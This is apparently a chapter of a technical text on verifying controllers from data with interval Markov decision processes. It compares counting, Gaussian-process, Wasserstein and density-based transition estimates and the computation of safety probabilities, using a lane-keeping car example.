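The method in the earlier paper by Nazeri and colleagues also has one action for each target cell j. It needs separate samples of the noise-free dynamics f and the additive noise w. The action for cell j is available in a cell if, from every state in that cell, some input brings the noise-free successor into a copy of cell j scaled by a factor λ. The algorithm checks this condition using noise-free samples and the Lipschitz constant. It then shifts the scaled copy by each recorded noise value and counts how many shifted copies lie inside a target cell and how many touch it. The rest of the calculation is the same.

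For a fixed controller the idea becomes simpler. The engineer runs the closed loop once without noise from the centre of each voxel, draws a box around the result using the closed-loop Lipschitz constant, and shifts the box by every noise sample. The boxes are as wide as the enclosures in the later method, so k > L still applies. In the experiments, a single set of 10,000 noise samples was enough for each of three models:

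| Benchmark | Cells | Transitions | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| car parking | 40 × 40 | 452,574 | 24 minutes |
| pendulum | 32 × 10 | 108,193 | 10 minutes |
| damped oscillator | 40 × 40 | 669,727 | 55 minutes |

These runs used 32 processor cores, and the car has different noise and obstacles from the one in the later paper, so the times are not directly comparable. The noise-free samples are additional, and for the car they amount to about 11.5 million simulated steps, based on the stated grid of 49 states per cell and 147 inputs per state.

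The bounds depended heavily on the permitted size of the scaled copies. When Nazeri and colleagues limited λ to 1, the bound for the car fell from 0.572 to 0.224, and the bounds for the pendulum and the oscillator fell to zero. A stricter limit leaves fewer actions available. This affects only synthesis, because a trained network has already chosen its actions.

### The older scenario-based intervals

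Earlier papers on similar abstractions computed the intervals with the scenario approach, a theory about optimisation problems whose constraints come from random samples. The algorithm discards the samples whose successor sets do not lie inside the target cell, then finds the smallest scaled copy of the cell that contains the remaining successor sets. The theory then bounds the probability that a new successor set falls outside this copy.

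The scenario approach derives its bounds differently, but the resulting equation is almost the same as Clopper–Pearson's. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, the lower bound solves the Clopper–Pearson equation with β/N on the left, where N is the number of samples and β is the error probability allowed for that bound alone. Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis*, use β/(2N) for both bounds where Clopper and Pearson use β/2. The scenario formula thus makes the allowed error probability N times smaller without any benefit. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove in *What Are the Odds?* that the scenario interval is a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson, and Nazeri and colleagues cite this result as their reason for switching to Clopper–Pearson.

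For a cell that none of the lane's 1,000 samples landed in, the extra factor raises the upper bound from 0.0128 to 0.0196. The upper bound in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* is looser, at 0.080, because Badings and colleagues considered the scenario approach too conservative for upper bounds and used Hoeffding's inequality instead.

The total error probability grows with the number of intervals. Coppola and colleagues, who assume that the noise-free dynamics are known, used 20,000 noise samples and set the error probability β to 10⁻⁸ per interval. For a model with 2,500 cells, their worst-case count of intervals gave a total error probability of about 0.12, so the confidence was only 88%. Badings and colleagues recommend counting only the distinct intervals that actually occur, which are often far fewer.

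Nazeri and colleagues ran their three benchmarks with both types of interval. The figures are lower bounds on the probability of reaching the goal safely from a fixed starting state:

| Benchmark | Scenario, 1,000 samples | Clopper–Pearson, 1,000 samples | Scenario, 10,000 samples | Clopper–Pearson, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car parking | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.490 | 0.572 |
| pendulum | 0.203 | 0.343 | 0.732 | 0.761 |
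| damped oscillator | 0.149 | 0.225 | 0.437 | 0.471 |

The better formula raised every bound without more data, but using ten times as many samples raised them far more. For the car, 1,000 samples were nearly useless with either formula, because the upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region was too high at each step and the car needs many steps to reach its goal.

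## Estimating transition probabilities through a learned model

Counting estimates each cell's transition probabilities using only the transitions that start in that cell. In the lane example, a thousand transitions from D don't improve the estimates for C, although a car at 1.01 and a car at 0.99 behave almost identically. An engineer can share data between cells by fitting one model to all the transitions, bounding the model's error, and computing the probability intervals from the model and the error bound.

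This can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, fitted their models to 100 samples and used them for partitions of 256 and 1,024 cells. Counting would have had no data for most of those cells. Their systems were easier than the lane because only the sensor was noisy and the motion was deterministic. Using a learned model also requires an assumption about the whole unknown function. Data can refute this assumption but not confirm it.

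### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression predicts an unknown function from noisy samples and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. It relies on a kernel κ(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at x and x′ should resemble each other. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel,

κ(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance.

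Suppose the data are d starting states x₁, …, x_d with measured successors y₁, …, y_d, collected in a vector Y. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of starting states, k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and each starting state, and σ_v² the noise variance that the regression uses. The prediction, called the posterior mean, and its variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_v² I)⁻¹ Y

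σ_D²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_v² I)⁻¹ k(x).

With a single sample, the mean and standard deviation can be computed by hand. Suppose a car at 1.5 moved to 0.6, and take ℓ = 1 and σ_v² = 0.01. At 1.5 the mean is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At 0.5, one length scale away, the mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.80. At −1.5 the mean is almost 0 and the standard deviation is almost 1, their values before any data.

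The formula for the variance does not contain Y, so for a given kernel, the standard deviation depends on where the engineer took samples but not on the successors measured there. It stays small near the data even if those successors vary erratically. It can bound the error only when combined with an assumption about the function.

With several state variables, each component of the successor state needs its own regression. If the controller picks from a list of actions, each action needs its own set of regressions.

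### From a standard deviation to an error bound

Jackson and colleagues assume that f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, instead of assuming that f was drawn at random from the Gaussian process. This space contains all weighted sums of kernel functions, such as a₁κ(x, z₁) + a₂κ(x, z₂), and their limits. Each function in it has a norm, which grows with the function's size and with how sharply it bends. The squared norm of a weighted sum is the sum of a_i a_j κ(z_i, z_j) over all pairs i and j.

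In the 2025 journal version of their later paper, which lists John Skovbekk as first author where the preprint lists John Jackson, Jackson and colleagues use the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every x in the region satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ c · σ_D(x), where c = B + R √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper bound on the norm of f. R limits the noise, whose tails must fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Γ is an upper bound on the information gain, a measure of how much d samples could reveal about the function. The regression must use σ_v² = 1 + 2/d, however small the real noise is. (The preprint by Jackson and colleagues multiplies the whole of c by R/σ_v. That cannot be right, because it would give an error of zero for noiseless data, even though a regression with σ_v² above 1 pulls its mean towards zero.)

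The inequality holds for all x at once, so the engineer incurs the failure probability δ once per regression, not once per interval as in counting, and can split cells later without lowering the confidence level. The noise condition also allows each starting state to depend on earlier outcomes, as it does in logged data. However, the starting states must be known exactly, which Jackson and colleagues call a limitation for real-world use.

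Jackson and colleagues prove the bound Γ ≤ d · ln(1 + s/σ_v²), where s is the largest value of κ(x, x). This bound is easy to compute but grows in proportion to the number of samples, d. With a squared exponential kernel, σ_D cannot fall faster than 1/√d, so with this bound the product c · σ_D never drops below about 1.2R. They say that infinite data could drive the error to zero, but this requires a sharper bound on Γ, which they note is possible with more detailed knowledge of the kernel.

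### From the error bound to a transition interval

The finite model needs bounds for a whole cell, so Jackson and colleagues use branch and bound to compute guaranteed limits for μ and σ_D over the cell. The search stops at a maximum depth or when the limits are close enough, for example within 0.001. This is the slowest part of their method. More data can loosen the limits at a given depth, because the sum that bounds μ gains a term with every sample.

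Let M be the set of predicted successors of a cell, and let ε be c times the largest σ_D in the cell. If M enlarged by ε on every side lies inside the target cell, the transition probability is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ for n state variables. If the enlarged set does not intersect the target cell, the probability is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If it overlaps the target cell's boundary, the interval for the transition probability is [0, 1].

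For the lane, take cell D = [1, 2], 2,000 samples, a sensor error with R = 0.01 and no gusts. Suppose the kernel has κ(x, x) = 1 and the engineer can justify B = 3. Branch and bound gives predicted successors between 0.4 and 0.8 and a largest standard deviation of 0.05.

1. Γ is 2,000 · ln(1 + 1/1.001), or about 1,385.
2. With δ = 0.01, c = 3 + 0.01 · √(2 · 1,390.9), or about 3.53.
3. ε = 3.53 · 0.05, or about 0.18.
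4. Every car in D therefore lands between 0.22 and 0.98, inside C = [0, 1).

The interval for moving from D to C is [0.99, 1]. The engineer can also choose a separate ε for each target. Jackson and colleagues prove that the best choice is the distance from M to the target's boundary, which is 0.2 here. The corresponding δ is so small that the lower bound is practically 1.

With B = 4 instead of 3, ε is 0.23, the enlarged set reaches 1.03, and the interval for C becomes [0, 1]. No choice of δ can prevent this. The result changes abruptly from nearly certain to uninformative when B passes about 3.47, because the assumed norm contributes all of c except the 0.53 from noise.

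Without gusts, a car at a given offset always moves to the same place, so the 0.99 describes the random draw of the data set, not the car's motion. It is a confidence level, but the finite model treats it as a transition probability. Over 50 steps at δ = 0.01, the lower bound would fall to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, even though the error bound either holds at every step or fails for the whole data set. The engineer can instead put [1, 1] into the model and subtract δ once from the overall confidence.

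If gusts move the car, the transition probabilities also depend on the distribution of the gusts. Suppose the sensor is accurate and x⁺ = f(x) + w, where w is normal with standard deviation 0.05. The same regression, with R = 0.05, estimates f, the average successor. Now c is 5.64, ε is 0.28, and f lies between 0.12 and 1.08 throughout D. Where f is 1.08, a gust brings the car back below 1 with probability 0.05, so the interval for C is [0.05, 1]. The probability of leaving the lane is below 10⁻⁷⁰. Counting gave an upper bound of 0.0128, although none of the 1,000 transitions had come near leaving the lane. The model's bound is far smaller because it assumes that the gusts have a normal distribution's tail, which 2,000 samples cannot confirm.

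### What the experiments achieved

| Study and system | Samples | Cells | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, three linear systems | 100 | 256 | some cells certified safe for 10 steps with probability 1 |
| 2020, nonlinear system | 100 | 1,024 | after 10 steps, guarantees only around the origin |
| 2025, nonlinear system | 2,000 | 16,384 | 38 minutes in total |
| 2025, aircraft with three state variables | 100,000 | 280, refined to 309,092 | 38.9% of the volume decided, then 75.7% |

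The aircraft experiment is the closest to verifying a learned controller, because Jackson and colleagues treated the aircraft and a given feedback controller as a single unknown closed loop. The aircraft had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and to visit a second area on the way if it had entered a restricted zone. A cell counts as decided if its bounds show whether the probability of meeting this requirement is at least 0.95. In the final partition, 49.3% of the volume met that threshold, 26.4% fell below it and 24.3% remained undecided. The 12 rounds of refinement took 35 hours. To keep the matrices small, the researchers fitted a local model for each region to the 1,000 nearest samples.

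They also compared the learned model with the true equations for a linear system with two variables. With 100 samples, the average transition interval was 48 times as wide under the learned model as under the true equations. This ratio fell to 24 with 500 samples and 16 with 2,000, so 20 times as much data reduced the average width only to a third.

Their calculation minimizes over both the actions and the adversary's choices, so its lower bound holds for every controller that picks from the listed actions, including a trained one. In a test with two actions and 400 samples for each, part of the region was safe whichever actions the controller chose.

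Jackson and colleagues' 2020 results are hard to reconcile with the error bound in the same paper, which uses an older constant, c = √(2B² + 300α ln³(2/δ)), where α is the information gain. For 100 samples, a noise level of 0.01 and a kernel with κ(x, x) = 1, α is at least 6.9. With δ = 0.05, c is then at least 320 even if B is zero. The posterior standard deviation cannot fall below about 0.001, so ε should be at least 0.32. But the linear examples use ε = 0.11 and report safety probabilities of 1, which would require a much smaller constant.

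### The unknown norm and kernel

The main objection to the method concerns B. An engineer can often relate a Lipschitz bound to masses, friction and sampling time, but the norm has no comparable physical meaning. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that other work often sets it by rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. They offer a formula instead:

‖f‖ ≤ (largest |f(x)| in the region) / √(smallest κ(x, x′) in the region).

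This formula is wrong in general, because a function can bend sharply without taking large values. For example, with a squared exponential kernel, an interval can be chosen so that the kernel value between its two ends is 0.9. Among all functions in the space that equal 1 at one end and −1 at the other, the one with the smallest norm stays between −1 and 1 on the whole interval. Its norm is √(2/0.1), or about 4.47, but the formula gives 1/√0.9, or about 1.05. The proof fails because it compares two matrices entry by entry, which does not establish the condition on the matrices as a whole. In the lane example, an error of this size in B would make the difference between an interval of [0.99, 1] and one of [0, 1]. The published shares of decided cells therefore show how precise the method can be if its constants are valid, but they do not establish that the constants are valid.

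Even a correct formula of this kind would need the largest value of |f|. The paper suggests using a Lipschitz constant estimated from data for this, which brings back the problem the model was supposed to avoid.

The squared exponential kernel's function space also excludes the linear test systems, so no finite B exists for them. Every function in the space tends to zero far from the origin, and a linear function such as 0.8x does not. Considering only a bounded region does not help, because functions in the space are analytic, so their values on any small region determine them everywhere. The same reasoning excludes the nonlinear test systems with two variables.

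A closed loop that contains a ReLU network is usually not analytic either, because the network has kinks. If the network chooses from a list of actions, the closed loop can also be discontinuous. The engineer can avoid these problems by fitting one regression per action to the system without its controller, then adding the network through its action sets.

Jackson and colleagues reply to the general worry by pointing out that functions in the space can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But using an approximation would add a term to the error bound for the difference, and the norm of the approximating function may grow quickly as the difference shrinks. A better reply is to change the kernel. Adding the term x · x′ to the squared exponential kernel brings linear functions into the space, and the spaces of Matérn kernels contain every sufficiently smooth function on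 a bounded box. Either change still requires a way to determine B.

Data can at least show that B is too small. If f equals 1 at one offset and −1 at another one metre away, its norm is at least √(2/(1 − κ)), where κ is the kernel value between the two offsets. This bound is 2.25 for a length scale of ℓ = 1 and 6.08 for ℓ = 3. A longer length scale makes σ_D smaller between samples, but it requires a larger B for the same function. In 2020 the researchers tuned the kernel's parameters to the training data. An engineer who does this and leaves B unchanged can get intervals too narrow to contain the true values. It is safer to fix the kernel and B beforehand, or to choose them from a separate data set and use the training data only to reject them.

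Jackson and colleagues point out that their transition rule works with any valid bound on the distance between the model and the system, not just this one. An engineer who assumes f is a random draw from the Gaussian process can use other published bounds in place of B, but the confidence then depends on that prior being right.

### When only the disturbance is unknown

Sometimes the engineer knows the equations of motion but not the distribution of the disturbance. If the noise is additive and the sensors are accurate, the engineer can compute the disturbance in each recorded transition as w = x⁺ − f(x, u) and use the same samples to estimate transition probabilities from every cell.

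One way to allow for sampling error is a Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a distance θ of the recorded one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose θ = 0.01 metres and every recorded gust would leave the car at least 0.5 metres inside the lane. Moving a share p of the probability over the edge requires an average move of at least 0.5p metres, so the car leaves the lane with probability at most 0.02 under any distribution in the ball. If the smallest margin is only 0.1 metres, the bound rises to 0.1. Unlike a count, this bound depends on how narrowly the car stayed in the lane.

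The radius θ must be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. For disturbances with m > 2 components, θ shrinks only as N^(−1/m) in the worst case, so halving it takes 8 times as many samples when m = 3 and 64 times as many when m = 6. Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) object in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* that such methods also assume a known property of the distribution, such as its variance or the range of possible values, and need many samples to reach high confidence.

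Their own method returns to counting. Instead of an enclosure, it uses the set of states that a cell can reach under each recorded disturbance, computed from the known dynamics. Its new contribution is two additional constraints on the adversary, which address a weakness of plain interval MDPs.

With a million samples and β = 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's margin makes every upper bound at least about 0.0033, even for a cell that no sample reached. If the lower bounds for individual cells are all zero, the adversary can spread the entire probability over 306 cells from which the goal seems unreachable, so the computed probability of success stays at zero. In a unicycle test, Gracia and colleagues found that increasing the samples from one million to ten million barely changed the poor result of the plain interval MDP. Clopper–Pearson bounds would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the adversary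 could still spread the probability over about 47,000 such cells.

To fix this, the method groups neighbouring cells into clusters and estimates an interval for each cluster too. A reachable set 0.3 metres wide never fits into a cell 0.25 metres wide, but it often fits into a cluster one metre wide. The cluster then has a positive lower bound, which the adversary has to respect. The other constraint restricts the adversary to cells the system can reach under a learned range of disturbances. About 13,800 samples are enough to show, with an error probability of one in a million, that a ball just large enough to hold all recorded disturbances contains at least 99.9% of the distribution. The paper reports needing up to 1,000 times fewer samples than earlier methods.

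The method was designed for synthesis, but the transition sets also work for a fixed controller if the adversary chooses among the controller's possible actions. The engineer can also combine the method with a learned model of f. The estimated disturbance x⁺ − μ(x) is then wrong by at most c · σ_D(x), and the engineer must enlarge each reachable set by this error as well as by the error in the cell under study. This replaces the assumption that gusts are normally distributed, although the regression still needs R.

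### Estimating the distribution of the successor directly

Gaussian process regression predicts the average successor state and requires a separate assumption about the noise. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, instead estimate the whole probability density of the successor. To estimate this density from state x, they give more weight to recorded transitions that start closer to x, then smooth the weighted successors.

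Suppose three observed cars started at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.8, and the smoothing width is 0.1. In a prediction for a new car at 1.5, their relative weights are 0.607, 1 and 0.011. If the first two ended well inside C and the third stayed in D, the estimated probability that the new car moves to C is about 0.99.

The noise can be heavy-tailed and need not be additive. The running example, a bistable switch with two variables, allows Cauchy noise, which has no finite variance. But the density must have bounded second derivatives and some bounded third derivatives, so the method does not cover deterministic motion. The proofs also assume that the starting states are drawn independently and uniformly.

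The error in the transition probabilities shrinks at the rate already given for the density's Lipschitz constant. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data with two variables and a million times as much with three. This guarantee is also asymptotic, so it does not certify the interval computed from any particular data set.

Conditional mean embeddings estimate the average of V(x⁺), the probability of staying safe from the next state, without first estimating a density. The estimate is a weighted sum of V over the recorded successors. The weights are the entries of (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x), where λ is a smoothing parameter. This is the Gaussian process formula with V(x⁺) in place of the measured successor. Zhang and Soudjani note that others have used such embeddings for policy synthesis both with and without finite abstractions.

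The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they do not form a probability distribution. A finite-sample guarantee again requires a bound on a norm in a kernel's space, here the norm of the map from states to successor distributions. The step function that is 1 inside a cell and 0 outside does not belong to the space of a continuous kernel, so an error bound for functions in that space does not directly bound a cell's transition probability. The matrix has an entry for every pair of samples, so 10,000 transitions require 100 million entries.

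### Neural networks and latent states

A neural network can be fitted to far more data and more state variables than a Gaussian process can. According to Gracia and colleagues, earlier work has turned neural networks, among other models, into interval or uncertain MDPs, but that work assumes a known disturbance distribution. Verification tools can bound the network's output over a cell, but the difference between the network and the real system remains a difficulty.

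If the engineer can observe noise-free successors, Lipschitz bounds for the system and the network also limit the network's error at states between the test points. For example, if every state lies within 0.05 metres of a test point, the largest measured error is 0.02 metres, and the Lipschitz constants are 1.2 and 1.5, the error is at most 0.02 + (1.2 + 1.5) · 0.05 = 0.155 metres everywhere. This method needs the same constant L_X as counting, and the number of test points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

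If the controller sees only camera images, the state is too large to partition. Splitting each pixel's range into two intervals would give 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells for a 64 by 64 image. A latent-space model uses an encoder, usually another network, to compress each image into a few numbers. With three such numbers and 20 intervals for each, the partition has 8,000 cells.

The compression must preserve the distinction between safe and unsafe states. If images of a car at 1.95 and at 2.05 get the same code, no partition of the codes can separate safe from unsafe. The code must also retain enough information to predict the distribution of the next code, or transitions will depend on the past in a way the finite model omits. Without proven bounds on both errors, the computed probability applies only to the latent model, not to the car.

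### Choosing an estimator

Counting is usually better for a system with few variables and a resettable simulator, because L_X is easier to justify than a norm. A learned model is more attractive when transitions are hard to collect and there is good reason to believe the dynamics are smooth.

| Estimator | Data access | State dimension | Noise | Assumption to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with enclosures | many transitions from every cell | low | any fixed distribution for which L_X is finite | L_X |
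| Gaussian process | hundreds to about 100,000 transitions with exact starting states | two or three in the experiments above | additive with light tails; gusts also need a distribution or residual counts | kernel, B and R |
| Known dynamics with disturbance samples | recorded or reconstructed disturbances | low | any fixed distribution | the equations of motion |
| Wasserstein ball | recorded or reconstructed disturbances | low, with few disturbance components | known variance or range | the equations of motion and the radius θ |
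| Density estimation | very many transitions from uniformly drawn states | one or two | heavy tails allowed, but the density must be smooth | bounded derivatives, with only an asymptotic guarantee |
| Conditional mean embedding | up to some 10,000 transitions without approximation | low if used with cells | need not be additive | a norm bound for the successor distributions |
| Neural network model | large data set and dense noise-free tests | moderate for fitting, low for certification | known distribution or separate noise samples | L_X and the network's own Lipschitz bound |
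| Latent-space model | many images with known safety labels | high before encoding, low after | depends on the latent estimator | bounds on the encoder's and the latent model's errors |

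## Computing the probability of staying safe

The intervals describe only one step, whether they come from counts or from a learned model. To bound the probability of staying in the lane for h steps, the engineer repeats the backward calculation from the continuous problem, but sums over cells instead of integrating and lets an adversary pick the probabilities within the intervals.

### The backward recursion

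Let Γ(c) be the set of distributions over next cells that the intervals for cell c allow, and V_k(c) the lower bound on the probability that a car in c at step k stays safe up to step h. As before, V_k is 0 for unsafe cells and V_h is 1 for safe ones. For safe cells at earlier steps,

V_k(c) = min over μ in Γ(c) of Σ μ(c′) · V_{k+1}(c′).

If the model keeps the network's action sets, the minimum also ranges over the actions in A_c. Suilen and colleagues call this method robust value iteration. Minimising one step at a time gives the worst case for the whole run, because the adversary's choice in one cell does not restrict its choices in other cells or at later steps.

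The minimum is a small linear program, but the engineer can solve it by sorting:

1. Give every successor cell its lower bound.
2. Subtract these from 1 to find how much probability is left.
3. Start with the successor that has the lowest V_{k+1} and raise it to its upper bound, or as far as the remaining probability allows.
4. Continue with the next lowest until nothing is left.

Suppose a cell has three successors with values 1, 0.8 and 0. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of the probability to assign. In the worst case, 0.05 goes first to the successor with value 0, then 0.3 to the one with value 0.8, and the last 0.05 to the one with value 1. The best case uses the reverse order.

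| Successor's value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | [0, 0.05] | 0.05 | 0 |
| Safety probability | | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The worst case is 0.55 · 1 + 0.40 · 0.8 = 0.87, and the best case is 0.80 · 1 + 0.20 · 0.8 = 0.96. The greedy rule is optimal because, in any other allowed distribution, some probability could be moved to a successor with a lower value, which would reduce the sum.

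The order of the successors can change between steps, so the engineer has to sort them again at each step. One sort is enough for the whole model because all cells use the same values V_{k+1}. The cells do not affect each other within a step, so a computer can process them in parallel. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) uses this to run the calculation on graphics processors.

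### Safe, unsafe and undecided cells

Running the recursion once with minima and once with maxima gives each cell a lower and an upper bound. The second run uses its own successor values, which are usually higher than those of the first. With action sets, the second run also takes the maximum over A_c. If the partition is label-preserving, both runs can use the same finite model.

The engineer then compares the bounds with the required safety probability:

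- If the lower bound is at or above the required level, the cell is safe.
- If the upper bound is below it, the cell is unsafe.
- Otherwise, the cell is undecided.

A cell with bounds of 0.87 and 0.96 is safe for a required level of 0.85, unsafe for 0.97 and undecided for 0.9. "Unsafe" means that the controller falls short of the required level from every state in the cell, although most runs from there may still stay in the lane.

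All these verdicts hold together with confidence 1 − β because they depend on the same event, that every interval in the model is correct. The engineer can therefore check any number of cells or required levels without dividing β again.

### How small leaks add up

In the counting example, none of the 1,000 enclosures from cell D touched the outside, but the upper bound on the probability of leaving the lane was 0.0128. Suppose the other three safe cells have the same amount of data and the same result. The adversary can then choose a 1.28% chance of leaving the lane at every step, whichever safe cell the car is in. The lower bound on the probability of staying in the lane for 50 steps is therefore (1 − 0.0128)⁵⁰, or about 0.52.

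The number of samples needed for a given guarantee follows from the formula for an untouched successor. With M samples per cell, its upper bound is q = 1 − (β/2)^(1/M), where β is the error probability for one interval. The car therefore survives one step with probability at least (β/2)^(1/M), and h steps with probability at least

(1 − q)^h = (β/2)^(h/M).

Requiring this to be at least ρ and taking logarithms gives

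M ≥ h · ln(2/β) / ln(1/ρ).

For β = 0.05/10,000, the first logarithm is 12.9. A guarantee of 0.99 over 50 steps therefore needs 50 · 12.9 / 0.01005, or about 64,000 samples per cell. The guarantee depends on the horizon and the number of samples only through their ratio:

| Samples per cell | Guarantee for 50 steps | Guarantee for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
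| 100,000 | 0.994 | 0.94 |

Recording 64,000 samples in each of the lane's four safe cells takes about 14 hours at five transitions per second. A partition with four variables and 20,736 cells would need 1.3 billion transitions, which would take more than eight years at the same rate. Raising the confidence by making β ten times smaller requires only 18% more data. If one of the 64,000 enclosures in every cell touches the outside, the guarantee falls only from 0.99 to 0.988.

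The guarantee also depends on how the engineer represents failure. If the model has separate states for leaving on the left and on the right, each has its own upper bound of 0.0128, and the adversary can use both at once. The 50-step guarantee then falls from 0.52 to 0.27. Merging the two states before counting avoids this loss.

### Safety without a time limit

As h grows, (β/2)^(h/M) tends to zero for any finite M. So if every cell may leak, however slightly, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The upper bound can still be 1, because every leak may be zero in the best case, and then every safe cell is undecided.

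The probability of staying in the lane forever is sometimes zero. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, a strong enough gust can push the car out from any offset, so the car will eventually leave the lane with probability 1. If the gusts are bounded, the car may stay safe forever, but the engineer cannot establish this from transition counts alone. She also has to know that some transitions are impossible, for instance because the car cannot move more than 0.1 metres per step. If the car provably never leaves a group of safe cells, the lower bound on its probability of staying safe from any of those cells is 1 for every horizon.

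Reaching a goal safely behaves better, because the car is exposed to the leak only until it arrives. Suppose the car reaches a parking space with probability at least 0.2 at each step, leaves the safe region with probability at most 0.0128, and otherwise keeps trying. The lower bound V for parking safely with no time limit satisfies

V = 0.2 + (1 − 0.2 − 0.0128) · V,

so V = 0.2/0.2128, or about 0.94. If the car has to pass through five such stages, the bound is 0.94⁵, or about 0.73. What matters is the ratio of progress to leak, and if the lower bound on progress is zero, the adversary can keep the car away from the goal forever.

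Nazeri and colleagues present their method as suitable for both finite and infinite horizons. This is reasonable for reaching a goal, as in their parking experiment, but a sound interval model built from counts gives no useful bound on the probability of staying safe forever. The problem would not show up in their implementation, because it leaves out successors that no sample reached. In the lane example, it would return a bound of 1 on this probability from the same 1,000 samples per cell.

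The stopping rule can introduce another error. A finite-horizon calculation ends after h steps, but without a finite horizon, solvers commonly stop when the values barely change. Standard value iteration starts with a probability of zero for reaching the target and works upwards, so it provides only lower bounds on infinite-horizon probabilities (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019, *Optimistic Value Iteration*). Stopping early is harmless if the target is somewhere the system should reach, such as a parking space. If the target is the unsafe set, stopping early makes the failure probability too low and the safety probability too high. For example, if the chance of entering the unsafe set is 10⁻⁷ per step and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the solver stops almost immediately and reports near-certain safety, when the correct lower bound is zero.

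Sound variants also compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target. The engineer needs this bound to verify perpetual safety. Hartmanns and Kaminski use the lower bound to guess an upper bound and then prove that the guess is valid.

### Requirements that go on forever

Some requirements combine safety with repetition, such as "never leave the lane, and return to its centre again and again". *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the automaton method to all requirements in linear temporal logic, including these. The difficulty of the calculation depends on whether the adversary can remove transitions.

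The paper calls an interval MDP stable if every transition has either a lower bound above zero or an upper bound of zero. The adversary can then change how likely a transition is, but not whether it is possible. In an unstable model, some intervals run from zero to a positive number, such as [0, 0.0128] for leaving the lane. The paper classifies the models of Nazeri and colleagues as unstable.

For stable models, the calculation first uses the graph of possible transitions alone to find the states from which success is certain and those from which it is impossible, as for an ordinary MDP. It then computes the probability of reaching the first group. For unstable models, this method can give the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a policy satisfies the requirement with probability at least 2/3, but the best guaranteed probability of reaching a state where success is certain is only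 1/3. The adversary can keep the system away from that state, but doing so forever would also satisfy the requirement. An unstable model therefore requires solving a game between the policy and the adversary, with an automaton whose next state can be chosen using only what has happened so far. An earlier paper, *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022), also used such a game for the lower bound.

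Bahmani and colleagues give two algorithms for stable models. One keeps a lower and an upper value for each state and repeats the greedy step until the two values meet. Without a correction, they may never meet. If the system can stay in a loop forever, the equation for that loop reduces to V = V, which any value satisfies, so an upper value that starts at 1 stays at 1. The algorithm therefore multiplies the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. It returns the lower values, which never exceed the true ones and come as close to them as desired if the factor is close enough to 1.

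The other algorithm alternates between finding the best policy against a fixed adversary and finding the adversary's best reply to that policy. It gives the exact value in exact arithmetic. The researchers ran both algorithms on models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions, and the two algorithms had similar running times.

Stability is hard to justify for models built from data. The paper argues that models from reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But this argument doesn't cover unobserved transitions, whose upper bounds can be set to zero only if we know they are impossible. Without that knowledge, the lane requirement above has a lower bound of zero, for the same reason as perpetual safety.

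Verifying a fixed controller is easier than the general problem because there is no policy left to choose, and so no game between the policy and the adversary. The engineer can compute the highest probability with which the adversary can violate the requirement, then subtract it from 1 to get the lowest probability of meeting the requirement. This is an ordinary MDP problem in which the adversary makes all the choices, even if some intervals include zero.

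### A single model with a separate error bound

The engineer can also give each transition one probability instead of an interval, solve the resulting Markov chain or MDP as usual for the probability of staying safe, and subtract a bound on the model's distance from the real system. Samari and colleagues describe both kinds of finite model as standard for stochastic systems.

In classical gridding with known dynamics, each cell has a representative point, usually its centre, and the transition probabilities from that point stand for the whole cell. Suppose that moving from the representative to any other state in the cell changes the probability of landing in any given set by at most ε. Let e_k be the largest error in the computed safety probability at step k. If the partition is label-preserving, e_h = 0. Each earlier step keeps the error from the later steps and adds at most ε, since safety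 probabilities lie between 0 and 1:

e_k ≤ e_{k+1} + ε, and therefore e₀ ≤ h · ε.

For example, let the closed loop be x⁺ = 0.5x + noise, where the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2 metres. In a cell of width w metres, the average successor shifts by at most w/4 between the centre and the edge, so ε is about 0.5w. Over 50 steps, the error bound is 25w. With one-metre cells the bound is 25, which is useless because probabilities can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.01 requires cells 0.4 millimetres wide, or about 10,000 cells for the lane. Because the bound grows with the number of steps, no positive ε is small enough for an unlimited horizon.

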